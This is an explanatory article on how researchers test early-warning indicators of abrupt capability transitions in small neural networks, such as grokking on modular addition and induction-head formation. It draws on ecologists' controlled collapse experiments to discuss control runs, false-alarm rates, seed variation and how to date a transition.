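# Testing AI precursor indicators on capability transitions induced in small models

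## What a controlled collapse experiment is, and its counterpart in AI training

In a controlled collapse experiment, ecologists repeatedly drive small laboratory populations to extinction on purpose and keep others in steady conditions for comparison. They want to learn whether a proposed warning sign, such as slower movement or wider swings in numbers, really comes before a collapse, and how often it appears when no collapse follows. AI researchers have begun to build a counterpart. They train many small models on tasks where an ability tends to arrive abruptly, add runs in which the ability never arrives, and compare how a proposed warning sign behaves in the two groups. A sign that proves reliable in these tests might one day help researchers predict when a much larger model is about to acquire a new ability.

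An analyst who looks through enough quantities in a record of an abrupt change will usually find one that moved beforehand. The ecologist John Drake said in the University of Georgia's *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species* that earlier claims about tipping points, on subjects from epileptic seizures to the climate, were mostly "after-the-fact explanations of anomalous observations without clear controls". *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) mentions an analysis of malaria records from Kericho, Kenya, that detected signals ahead of epidemics between 1981 and 1993. Such records include no comparison population where infection stayed low, so nobody can tell from them how often the signals appear when no epidemic follows.

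The difficulty is worse for the largest AI models. A developer usually trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once and at great cost. Developers run many smaller experiments first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. But the developer has no second full-scale run to compare with the final one. If a measurement rises during that run and a new ability then appears, the developer has one success but doesn't know how often the measurement gives false alarms. If no new ability follows, the alarm may have been false, or the run may have ended too soon.

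### The vocabulary of training

The models are neural networks. A network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the fixed scheme for combining the weights with an input to produce an output. A training run takes one network from random starting weights to a finished model. At each step, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that grows with the error in the network's outputs) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

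At intervals during training, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can later load and examine as though training had stopped there. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that each run in the Pythia suite, a family of openly released language models, took 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one before training began, ten at steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and one at every thousandth step after that.

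The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Everything else the experimenter sets, including the architecture, data and training settings, makes up the configuration. Pythia originally included one run per model size. Because conclusions from single runs can mislead, Van der Wal and colleagues added runs with nine more seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest of these sizes ended with unusual scores, and the loss had spiked in both.

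Held-out test data are examples that the experimenter keeps out of training to check whether a model has learned something that carries over to new cases or has only memorized its training examples. Small models can fit their training examples long before they answer held-out ones correctly. This delayed improvement, which is often sudden, is called grokking. Researchers first reported it in networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value, as hours do on a clock.

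A transition is the abrupt appearance of a capability during training, which the experimenter dates by a criterion fixed beforehand. Grokking is a clear case, and it shows why transitions are hard to forecast. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) points out that the standard loss and accuracy curves give no advance warning. Two networks can both answer every training example correctly and fail on unseen ones, even though one is about to grok and the other never will.

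So researchers look for a precursor indicator, a quantity they can measure during training and claim changes before the capability appears. One candidate, from *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), measures how far the weights in a network's first layer concentrate on a few frequencies. A detector built on it raised an alarm before the transition in all 15 networks that grokked. It also raised an alarm in all five networks trained on random answers, where there was no rule to find and the networks never generalized.

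### How ecologists run the experiment

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, some on a constant food supply and others on a shrinking one. They were looking for critical slowing down, the slower recovery from small disturbances that theory predicts as a system nears certain kinds of tipping point. According to the University of Georgia, the underfed populations reached the tipping point after roughly 300 days and the last of them died out on day 416, while the control populations persisted. Four statistical indicators showed that the tipping point was approaching as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand. The control populations did not show this pattern. When Drake and Griffen analysed the declining populations without comparing them with the controls,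 fluctuations left over from before the food began to shrink obscured the signal.

A more recent experiment tracks individual organisms as well as population size. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) filled 30 matchbox-sized containers with growth medium and put about 60 *Paramecium caudatum* into each. This single-celled pond organism had a generation time of about 23 hours in their laboratory. After two weeks of growth, they left ten populations alone, exposed ten to copper sulphate, and added five predatory flatworms, all at once, to each of the last ten. The copper sulphate started at 5% of a dose that had killed a dense population in preliminary tests and rose by the same amount every day for ten days. A camera on a robotic gantry filmed every container for 12 seconds every three hours, and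 software extracted swimming speed, body length and the number of individuals. Cerini and colleagues counted a population as collapsed once its numbers fell below 10% of their level after ten days of growth.

Every population exposed to copper collapsed, on average 5.34 generations after the first dose. Swimming speed diverged from the controls first, at 3.18 generations, followed by body length at 3.96. The population counts then became more variable relative to their average, 1.13 generations before the collapse, and abundance diverged from the controls at 4.83 generations. Swimming speed therefore gave about two generations' warning, roughly twice as much as the variability of the counts. A second statistical method found the same order for speed, length and abundance, but it put the changes in speed and length closer together and the change in abundance at 5.95 generations, so the order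 is more certain than the lead times.

The flatworms produced no such sequence. Numbers began to fall as soon as the predators were added, and neither speed nor body length changed clearly beforehand. Cerini and colleagues suspect that the pressure was too sudden and the containers too small for the animals to respond. An indicator that works for one cause of collapse may not work for another.

Cerini and colleagues excluded a control population that collapsed for no known reason and two populations that survived with predators, then analysed the remaining 27. These exclusions make sense for a study of what normally precedes a collapse. They would be a mistake in a study of false alarms, because an alarm could turn out to be wrong when a population comes under stress and survives.

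Compare all this with a field record. A biologist who watches one lake or one herd decline usually has to guess at the cause, has no second copy of the lake, and has no matching lake that stayed healthy. In the laboratory the experimenters know what they did and on which day they started. With ten copper populations they can separate a regular order of events from a coincidence. (None of this guarantees that a signal will work outdoors: O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, report the difficulty in their title.)

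Populations that do not collapse also let researchers measure the rate of false alarms, which they cannot get from an archive of disasters. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) set up 60 tubes of a predatory ciliate. They held the food constant in a quarter of the tubes and cut it to nothing over 10, 15 or 20 days in the others. They counted a warning when a combined indicator rose above its own running average by a set number of standard deviations. At a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before collapse, but they were false positives more than half the time. At two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%, and the method still detected up to 65% of the collapses.

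Even with those two rates fixed, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common collapse is. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 monitored populations are heading for collapse. An alarm with a 65% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate goes off correctly for 325 of them and wrongly for 50 of the others, so 87% of alarms are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are heading for collapse, the same alarm goes off correctly about 33 times and wrongly 95 times, so only about one alarm in four is right. Jarvis-Cross and colleagues point out that a study of only known collapses measures how likely the signal is when a collapse is coming, whereas a forecaster needs to know how likely a collapse is once the signal appears.

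### The same parts in AI training

Each part of the ecologists' design has a counterpart in the training of small models.

| Collapse experiment | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| One population in its container | One training run of a small model |
| Replicate populations under the same treatment | Runs that share a configuration and differ in seed |
| Shrinking food supply or rising dose of copper | An adjustable training setting, such as the amount of training data or how often passages in it repeat |
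| Collapse, for example a fall below 10% of earlier numbers | Transition, for example a rise in test accuracy above a level fixed beforehand |
| Undisturbed population | Control run, in which the capability does not arrive |
| Swimming speed, body length, variability of counts | Precursor indicators |
| A film of each container every three hours | A measurement or checkpoint at regular intervals of steps |
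| Generations between first signal and collapse | Lead time: steps between alarm and transition |

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closest to a full version of this design. Howe trained 45 small language models. Thirty shared one configuration and differed only in seed, and all of them acquired the capability under study. He designed the other 15 so that they could not acquire it. He argues that public collections of models would not have worked because they typically hold one run per configuration.

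The analogy is useful but imperfect in several ways, the first of which concerns controls. Water fleas given their usual food survive, so an ecologist gets a control population by leaving the conditions unchanged. But a training run left alone will often acquire the capability, so the experimenter has to prevent this to get a control run. Howe did so by removing the repeated passages from the training data in ten runs and removing a network layer in five.

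The experiments also differ in whether the adjustable setting changes during the run. The copper concentration rises day by day while the *Paramecium* live in it. In a typical small-model study, the experimenter chooses the data and settings at the start, and training carries the model towards its transition. *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming* (Jarvis, McCann and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that is a closer match in this respect. The researchers kept 15 flasks of algae at five constant temperatures, three flasks to each, for 64 days. At intervals they replaced about 40% of the algae in every flask with fresh medium and tracked how quickly the numbers recovered.

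A new capability also differs from a collapse in that it starts from nothing, whereas whatever is lost in a collapse could be measured all along. Ecology does offer a test of emergence, in the epidemic experiment that Jarvis-Cross and colleagues analysed. Eight populations of water fleas steadily received small numbers of animals infected with a gut parasite. Four populations stayed at 10°C, too cold for the parasite to spread. The other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and on day 60 reached 12°C, the temperature at which a model of the disease predicted that an epidemic would take off. Before that day, average infection rose convincingly in one warmed population and one control, and variability rose in two warmed populations and one control.

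Jarvis-Cross and colleagues blame sparse data. Before day 60, their samples of twelve animals contained at most two infected animals in the controls and at most five in the warmed populations, so one or two extra cases could look like a trend. A model's test score before a transition is similarly uninformative because it is near chance, which is a good reason to look for indicators inside the model.

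The biggest problem with the analogy is that a network in training is never in a steady state before the transition. Ecologists let their populations settle first, which is why Clements and Ozgul discarded all data from before day 12. A network's weights change from the first training step and keep changing even when the usual curves look flat. *ILDR* (2026), a study of early detection in grokking, describes a model that keeps reorganizing its internal representations long after the training loss has levelled off.

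An alarm that compares new readings with an earlier baseline can mislead if the measured quantity is already rising during the baseline. The frequency detector in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* used the opening stretch of training as its baseline and raised an alarm when a reading was three standard deviations above the baseline average. In nearly every network the alarm came at the first reading after the baseline ended, presumably because the quantity was already rising. The median lead time was 10,000 steps with a baseline of 2,500 steps, 7,500 with a baseline of 5,000, and 2,500 with a baseline of 10,000. The baseline and lead time add up to 12,500 steps in each case, so the choice of baseline determined the lead time, and the alarm gave no information about when the transition would come.

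### The steps of a study

A study that takes these difficulties into account proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Choose a small task on which a capability arrives abruptly, and write down the criterion that will date its arrival.
2. Decide how many seeds to run, which settings to vary, and which to hold fixed.
3. Build the control runs. Some should be blocked runs, which lack the data or the architecture that the capability needs. A few of those should be trap runs, in which the experimenter expects the indicator to rise anyway.
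4. Choose the indicators, with a reason why each should move before the transition, and include the plain training loss for comparison.
5. Set the alarm thresholds on a first batch of runs and then record them as a frozen rule before the test runs exist. The reason for the order is that a wide search nearly always finds a winner. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tried 63 combinations of metric, baseline and threshold on one type of network. A single combination caught every transition early without a false alarm, and the paper treats that result as exploratory.
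6. Train fresh runs, and apply the frozen rule before anyone looks at which of them acquired the capability.
7. Count the transitions that the rule missed and the control runs in which it raised an alarm, and measure the lead time wherever it succeeded.
8. Repeat the test on configurations that played no part in setting the rule, and only then ask what the result might mean for a larger model.

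## Choosing a small task and dating its transition

Researchers may know when a transition occurs in one of three ways. For a few very simple networks, they can calculate the training step in advance from an equation. For others, they can control the timing by adjusting a setting. They may know from earlier runs, for example, that more training data makes the transition happen earlier and that too little prevents it. For most tasks, they can only train the model and find the transition on the curve afterwards.

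An observed date is enough to score an alarm if the researchers decided beforehand how to read it off the curve. But observing transitions without varying their timing is a weak test. If every run reaches its transition near step 10,000, a detector that uses no information from the network and always goes off at step 9,000 will look excellent. The test therefore needs a setting that moves the transition across a wide range of steps and, at some values, prevents it. A derived date is optional, and is useful mainly for checking the measuring procedure on a case where the researchers already know the answer.

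### Deriving the date from theory

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the transition dates for deep linear networks. The simplest of these networks multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another, with no operation in between. A single table could compute the same thing, but the second changes how the network learns.

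The training data contain features of different strengths. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The split between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the split between bird and fish, so it has a larger strength, s. The network's own version of a feature, u, starts at a small value u₀, and training drives it towards s at a rate of 2u(s − u)/τ, where τ is one divided by the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment). While u is tiny its growth is tiny too, because the correction to each table is proportional to the weights in the other, and those are still close to zero. Growth speeds up as u rises and dies away as u approaches s. The time needed to go from u₀ to u is

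t = (τ / 2s) × ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

If u₀ = 0.001, a feature of strength 2 reaches half strength (u = 1) at t = (τ/4) × ln(1,999), or 1.90τ. A feature of strength 1 reaches half strength (u = 0.5) at t = (τ/2) × ln(999), or 3.45τ. At 1.90τ, the weaker feature has reached only about 4% of its final value.

Smaller starting weights make the jump look sharper because they lengthen the plateau without changing the duration of the rise. With u₀ at one millionth, the feature of strength 1 reaches half strength at 6.91τ instead of 3.45τ, but it still takes 2.20τ to climb from 10% to 90%. A network with a single table of weights has no plateau. When it starts from near zero, both features reach half strength at 0.69τ. An experimenter therefore has two networks that learn the same function, one abruptly and the other smoothly.

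The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights balanced between the two tables, and features that do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulated networks that started from random weights and found it a reasonable approximation. It also approximated a nonlinear network fairly well on the same task, though they expect this to depend on the problem.

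These equations describe a plateau in the training error, but grokking happens after that error has reached zero. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) solves two models of grokking. The simpler one classifies points on a line as positive or negative, and its only adjustable number is the position of the boundary. No point lies within ε of zero, so any boundary inside that gap classifies every point correctly. Training moves the boundary from its starting position b towards the average position of the training examples, m. Training errors end once the boundary has passed the last training example before the gap, but test errors end only when it enters the gap.

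Without any penalty on the boundary's size, the boundary enters the gap at time ln[(b − m)/(ε − m)]. In Žunkovič and Ilievski's example, b = 21, m = 0.7 and ε = 1, so this time is 4.2. If the nearest positive training example sits at 6, the training error reaches zero at ln(20.3/5.3), or 1.3, and the model still makes test errors for another 2.9 units of time. If m lies outside the gap, the boundary also settles outside it, and the test error never reaches zero. For random training sets with two examples per class and ε = 0.4, their formula gives a 64% chance that the test error reaches zero.

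The model has two drawbacks. Typical random samples produce no long delay, so Žunkovič and Ilievski had to shift the training examples away from the gap to get one. The model also leaves out feature learning, the formation of new internal representations, which they call a crucial aspect of grokking. It therefore can't be used to test indicators that measure those representations.

### Grokking on modular addition

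Modular addition has become the usual test case since Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022), largely because researchers have worked out what the trained network does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 40 plus 90 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, using the whole training set at every step.

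Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle. It adds the angles using trigonometric identities and picks the answer that matches their sum. It does this at five frequencies at once, which reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Removing any one of the five sharply raised the loss, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

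The same analysis divides training into three phases. During memorization, up to about step 1,400, the network fits its training examples without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, up to about step 9,400, test accuracy hardly moves, but the training loss with the five frequencies removed keeps rising, which means the network increasingly depends on them. During cleanup, up to about step 14,000, the network loses what remains of the memorized solution. Test accuracy jumps in this last phase, after the new mechanism is largely in place.

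So a suitable indicator has thousands of steps to give warning. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to follow only because they had already studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, says that researchers typically derive their measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

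The network abandons a solution that already fits every training example mainly because of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general rule takes longer to learn than memorization but needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Memorization needs larger weights with every example added, while the weights the rule needs don't grow with the dataset. There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorization needs smaller weights than the rule and grokking should not occur. Varma and colleagues tested this by continuing to train networks that had already grokked, but on fewer examples. Test accuracy collapsed to near zero below a certain dataset size, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on that size.

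The amount of training data is therefore the setting that affects the delay most. Nanda and colleagues found that with plenty of data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay. With less data the delay grows, and Varma and colleagues describe the growth as faster than exponential. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked and also found that the share of data used for training had the steepest effect on timing.

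Weight decay moves the date too, within limits. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths, on a clock with 97 hours:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
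| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | about 43,700 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 shortened the delay by a factor of six. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a factor of ten for weak weight decay from a solvable linear model and reports the same scaling on modular addition. The formula in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* implies a factor of about 4.4 and leaves more than a quarter of the variation in timing unexplained. Higher weight decay reliably shortens the delay, but researchers have to measure by how much on their own task.

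The learning rate has less effect on when the transition occurs. In the 297-run formula, doubling it shortens the wait by about 29%. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that the learning rate moved the date about twofold, while the overall size of the weights moved it about nineteenfold. It also found that holding the weights large delayed grokking but did not prevent it, so a run meant to have no transition may only have been stopped too early. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or similar regularization, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay, so turning it off does not guarantee a run without a transition.

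Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it usually appears.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are closer to what language models do in practice. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a story mentions Maud Ferrar and the name Maud comes up again later, an induction head finds the earlier Maud and raises the probability that Ferrar comes next.

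This takes two steps. In one layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Ferrar" carries the information "preceded by Maud". In a later layer, the induction head matches the second "Maud" to that record and copies "Ferrar" into the prediction. The circuit normally needs at least two layers, which is why Howe could block it by removing one. The second step depends on the first, so the previous-token head is an obvious candidate for an alarm.

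The heads form abruptly and early in training, and nothing outside the network seems to trigger them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that their formation did not coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) showed that researchers can predict when the heads form by using two training settings. These are the batch size, B, which is the number of passages the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size, C, which is the length of each passage in tokens.

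Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with 50 million weights, and some larger ones, on a billion tokens of web text. To measure the heads, they fed each model a random sequence of tokens twice over and recorded how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token that had followed it in the first. The number of updates before this score took off was close to

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

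With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 passages, it gives about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. A larger batch therefore makes the transition come earlier when measured in updates but later when measured in tokens, so a lead time is hard to interpret unless its unit is reported. Model size made no significant difference.

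Predicted and observed dates correlated at 0.986. However, the runs used between about 500 and 2 million tokens per update, and over so wide a range a correlation can be very high even when individual predictions are well off. Still, if the settings alone give the approximate date before training starts, an indicator based on the network's internals has to improve on that estimate to be useful.

When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the score rose more steeply and ended higher, but the date of the transition did not change significantly. When repetition was rare enough, no heads formed. In another experiment, they varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of positions were recurrences, heads formed unless the reliability was only 10% or 20%. At 10% reliability, heads never formed, however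 common the recurrences. An experimenter can therefore use batch and context size to change when heads form, and repetition to control whether they form.

### Comparing the tasks

The last column of this table shows how closely each task resembles the abilities that worry people in large models, such as breaking into computer systems.

| Task | Cost of a run | Sharpness | Known mechanism | Resemblance to a capability of concern |
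|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Trivial | Adjustable through the starting weights | Complete, with an equation for each feature | Very slight: the network can learn only linear relations |
| Solvable grokking models | Trivial | Test error reaches exactly zero at a definite time | Complete | Very slight: no internal features form |
| Modular addition | Low: one layer, a few thousand examples, tens of thousands of steps | High after a long plateau, but blurred near the critical dataset size | Thorough: angles on a circle at a few frequencies | Slight: a single rule, and the same examples at every step |
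| Induction heads | Moderate: 50 million weights and up to a billion tokens | High, but lower when repetition is scarce | Good: two heads in sequence | Closest: the heads form in language models during ordinary training, though copying is a simple skill |

No single task is enough. The linear network is worth a day's work because it tests whether the measuring procedure can recover a transition date that an equation supplies. Modular addition takes so little compute that it can be run hundreds of times, so it can provide most of the data on hits and false alarms. Induction heads take more compute, but there is little reason to trust an indicator on language models if it fails on induction heads. Using both modular addition and induction heads also guards against a misleading success. In grokking under weight decay, the total size of the weights falls before the test score rises, so a detector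 that only tracks this fall could do well on modular addition, while the formation of induction heads could have no equivalent signal.

### Jumps that come from the metric

A sudden jump in a performance curve does not prove that the network itself changed suddenly. Some skills, called emergent abilities, appear suddenly as language models grow larger. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the curves become smooth under a score that gives partial credit.

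Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, then 90%, then 99%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3%, then 35%, then 90%. The underlying skill improved throughout, but the score stayed near zero at first and then rose sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues were discussing models of different sizes, but the same thing can happen during a single training run.

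The remedy is to plot a continuous measure alongside accuracy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for any claim of emergence. This could be the probability the model assigns to the correct answer or the loss on held-out examples. If the continuous measure improves steadily throughout, anyone could have extrapolated it, so an indicator deserves little credit for raising an alarm before the jump in accuracy.

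Some transitions pass this check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored training checkpoints on multiple-choice exams by the probability of the correct choice and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both measures still improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token in the answer, and models that differed only in random seed still formed separate clusters. Other jumps disappear on closer analysis. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a re-analysis of several thousand models on public leaderboards found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

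On modular addition, the answer is a single token, and the continuous test loss drops suddenly when accuracy jumps. For induction heads, the transition date depends on the metric. Aoyama and colleagues' models chose among 50,257 tokens, and accuracy doesn't change while the correct token rises from last place to second. The token's average rank and the attention score both changed slightly earlier than accuracy. An alarm could therefore appear to precede the transition only because accuracy was slow to change.

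Accuracy is still useful. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a metric also has to reflect actual mastery of the task. A person who needs a correct ten-token answer can't use one with only nine correct tokens. A sensible approach is to date the transition by accuracy and use the continuous score to check that a transition occurred.

### Fixing the date

Suppose a run reaches 50% test accuracy at step 3,000, 90% at step 3,300 and 99% at step 3,800, and an alarm goes off at step 3,200. If we date the transition to the step where accuracy reaches 50%, the alarm was 200 steps late, but with a threshold of 90% it was 100 steps early, and with 99% it was 600 steps early. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the alarm can therefore make a late alarm count as an early one.

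One option is to define the threshold relative to the run, for example as half of its highest accuracy. This suits scores without a natural ceiling. Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches left models with weaker induction heads, so a fixed threshold on the attention score would date the weak heads late or miss them. (They avoided thresholds by fitting straight-line segments to the curve and taking the first bend as the date, which marks the beginning of the rise.) A relative threshold can record false transitions, however, because even a run that has learned nothing has a maximum. If a control run's accuracy wanders between 0.5% and 2%, it will eventually cross half its maximum and be recorded as a transition. The rule therefore needs a floor below which nothing counts. It also can't be applied until the run ends, which is acceptable for scoring an old alarm but doesn't help anyone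 watching a run in progress.

An absolute threshold, such as 90% accuracy on held-out examples, means the same thing in every run, but whether a run that stops partway counts as a transition depends on where the threshold is set. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks near the critical dataset size and found at least six that had clearly settled at middling accuracy by the end; the one they illustrate reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time, some for millions of steps, before generalizing fully. The network at 83% has acquired the capability under a 50% threshold but not under a 90% threshold, so the same alarm would be a hit in the first case and a false alarm in the second. The experimenter has to either decide in advance how to classify such runs or avoid settings that produce them.

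The third option, a sustained threshold, counts a crossing only if accuracy stays above the line for, say, five measurements in a row, and dates the transition to the first of the five. This matters because test accuracy can spike and fall back, as it did several times in the run that ended at 83% before it settled. The drawback is that training has to continue for a while after the crossing. If a run ends too soon, we can't tell whether accuracy would have stayed above the line.

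For a test of warnings, an absolute threshold with the sustained condition seems best, set at the lowest accuracy at which the capability would matter to anyone. This is the strictest test of the indicator. In the invented run, if a system that succeeds half the time is already useful or dangerous, the alarm at step 3,200 was late, even though it came 600 steps before 99% accuracy. Also reporting the lead time at two or three other thresholds takes little extra work and shows readers how much the verdict depends on the choice of threshold.

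However careful the rule, a transition cannot be dated more precisely than the spacing of the measurements allows. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per run, spaced 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million. At 128 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, that spacing is about 760 updates, and their formula puts the transition at about update 1,300. If the alarm came a few hundred updates before the transition, both could fall between the same two checkpoints and the lead would be missed. Since the formula predicts roughly when the transition will occur, an experimenter could take more frequent measurements over that period. Measuring every 25 updates for the first 3,000 would take 120 measurements and would date both the alarm and the transition to within 25 updates.

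## How many training runs to repeat, and what to hold fixed

A single training run is weak evidence, because the random seed alone can determine whether a model acquires the capability. If two training setups are each run only once, any difference between them may come from the seeds.

Misleading results from a single seed are common in machine learning. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a self-improvement method for language models based on majority voting. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11 old ones, a net gain. Two more seeds, scored on the same 175 problems, both gave net losses: one gained 19 and lost 29, and the other gained 18 and lost 24. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes an error score that, with one seed, fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. The average of three fresh seeds stayed at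 about 0.040 at every size.

### Measuring a rate instead of a run

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) uses the grokking rate as its unit of evidence. This is the share of runs under the same conditions that grok, usually measured over ten or more seeds. Ootani trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on modular arithmetic written as text, so that modulo 10, for example, "7+5=" should produce 2. A run counted as grokked if its best accuracy on held-out examples reached 70%. This rule is looser than a sustained threshold, since a brief spike would count, but the main results also held at 60% and 80%.

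The rate of grokking depends heavily on coverage, the share of all possible inputs that appear in the training data. On a harder task, a × b + c × d on the ten-hour clock, none of five runs grokked at 10% coverage, three did at 20% and all five did at 40%. With ten seeds at 20% coverage, four grokked. On a related task, (a + b) × (c + d), none of three runs grokked at 20% coverage, but three of ten did when Ootani repeated the experiment with more seeds. The first result is consistent with a true rate of 30%, at which all three runs would fail about a third of the time.

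Weight decay matters as much. On simple addition with 80% coverage, the model grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. The question of whether this model groks addition therefore makes sense only when the settings are specified.

### Holding the computer fixed

Runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In many programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The number of processor threads sharing a calculation affects this order.

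Ootani trained the model on addition with 300 seeds, once using one thread and once using four. Everything else was identical, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 49 of the 300 pairs, one run grokked and the other did not. Seed 57 went from 80% accuracy with one thread to 0% with four, and seed 132 went from 25% to 100%. The overall rate barely changed, with 74 runs grokking with one thread and 81 with four. Similarly, moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the totals were 86 and 85.

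The number of changed outcomes depends on the accuracy threshold, especially in the comparison of devices, where it ranged from 8 to 23 as the threshold varied from 60% to 80%. Ootani also leaves open whether larger models are as sensitive, since averaging over many more weights might dampen the rounding errors. But if an experimenter retrains small models from the same seeds on another machine to measure an extra indicator, some runs would have different outcomes from the originals. It is safer to save the checkpoints the first time and to record the thread count, device and software versions.

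Ootani describes three findings from the same project that turned out to be wrong. One task seemed too hard for the model to learn. A change in thread count seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and running on a graphics processor seemed to cut the rate of grokking from 95% to 45%. The last two effects disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds under both conditions. Ootani attributes all three errors to the seed, but this explanation doesn't fit the first. The model had failed that task with all ten seeds at about 8% coverage, and more seeds would probably have failed too. Raising coverage to 40% exposed the error, because the model then learned the task.

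### When the outcomes fall into two groups

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports on far more models, trained to find out how chance affects claims of sudden emergence. In one task, models added long numbers, writing the digits in reverse order. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the other task, models counted from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The experimenters varied the width and depth of the networks and trained 200 models of each size on addition and 250 on counting, several thousand in all.

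At many sizes the scores formed two peaks, one of models that had mastered the longer problems and one of models that had mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly from low to high because the high-scoring peak became taller than the low-scoring one. The share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually over most of the range.

Training only one model per size can make a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%. About 43% of researchers who train one model at each size will see only failures up to some size and only successes above it. They will disagree about where the threshold lies, because the jump can come after the first, second or third size. On the counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump with increasing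 size while another produced a nearly straight line.

On addition, the group of successful models appeared abruptly, rather than gradually, once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. The tasks therefore seem to need a minimum capacity, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most models succeed.

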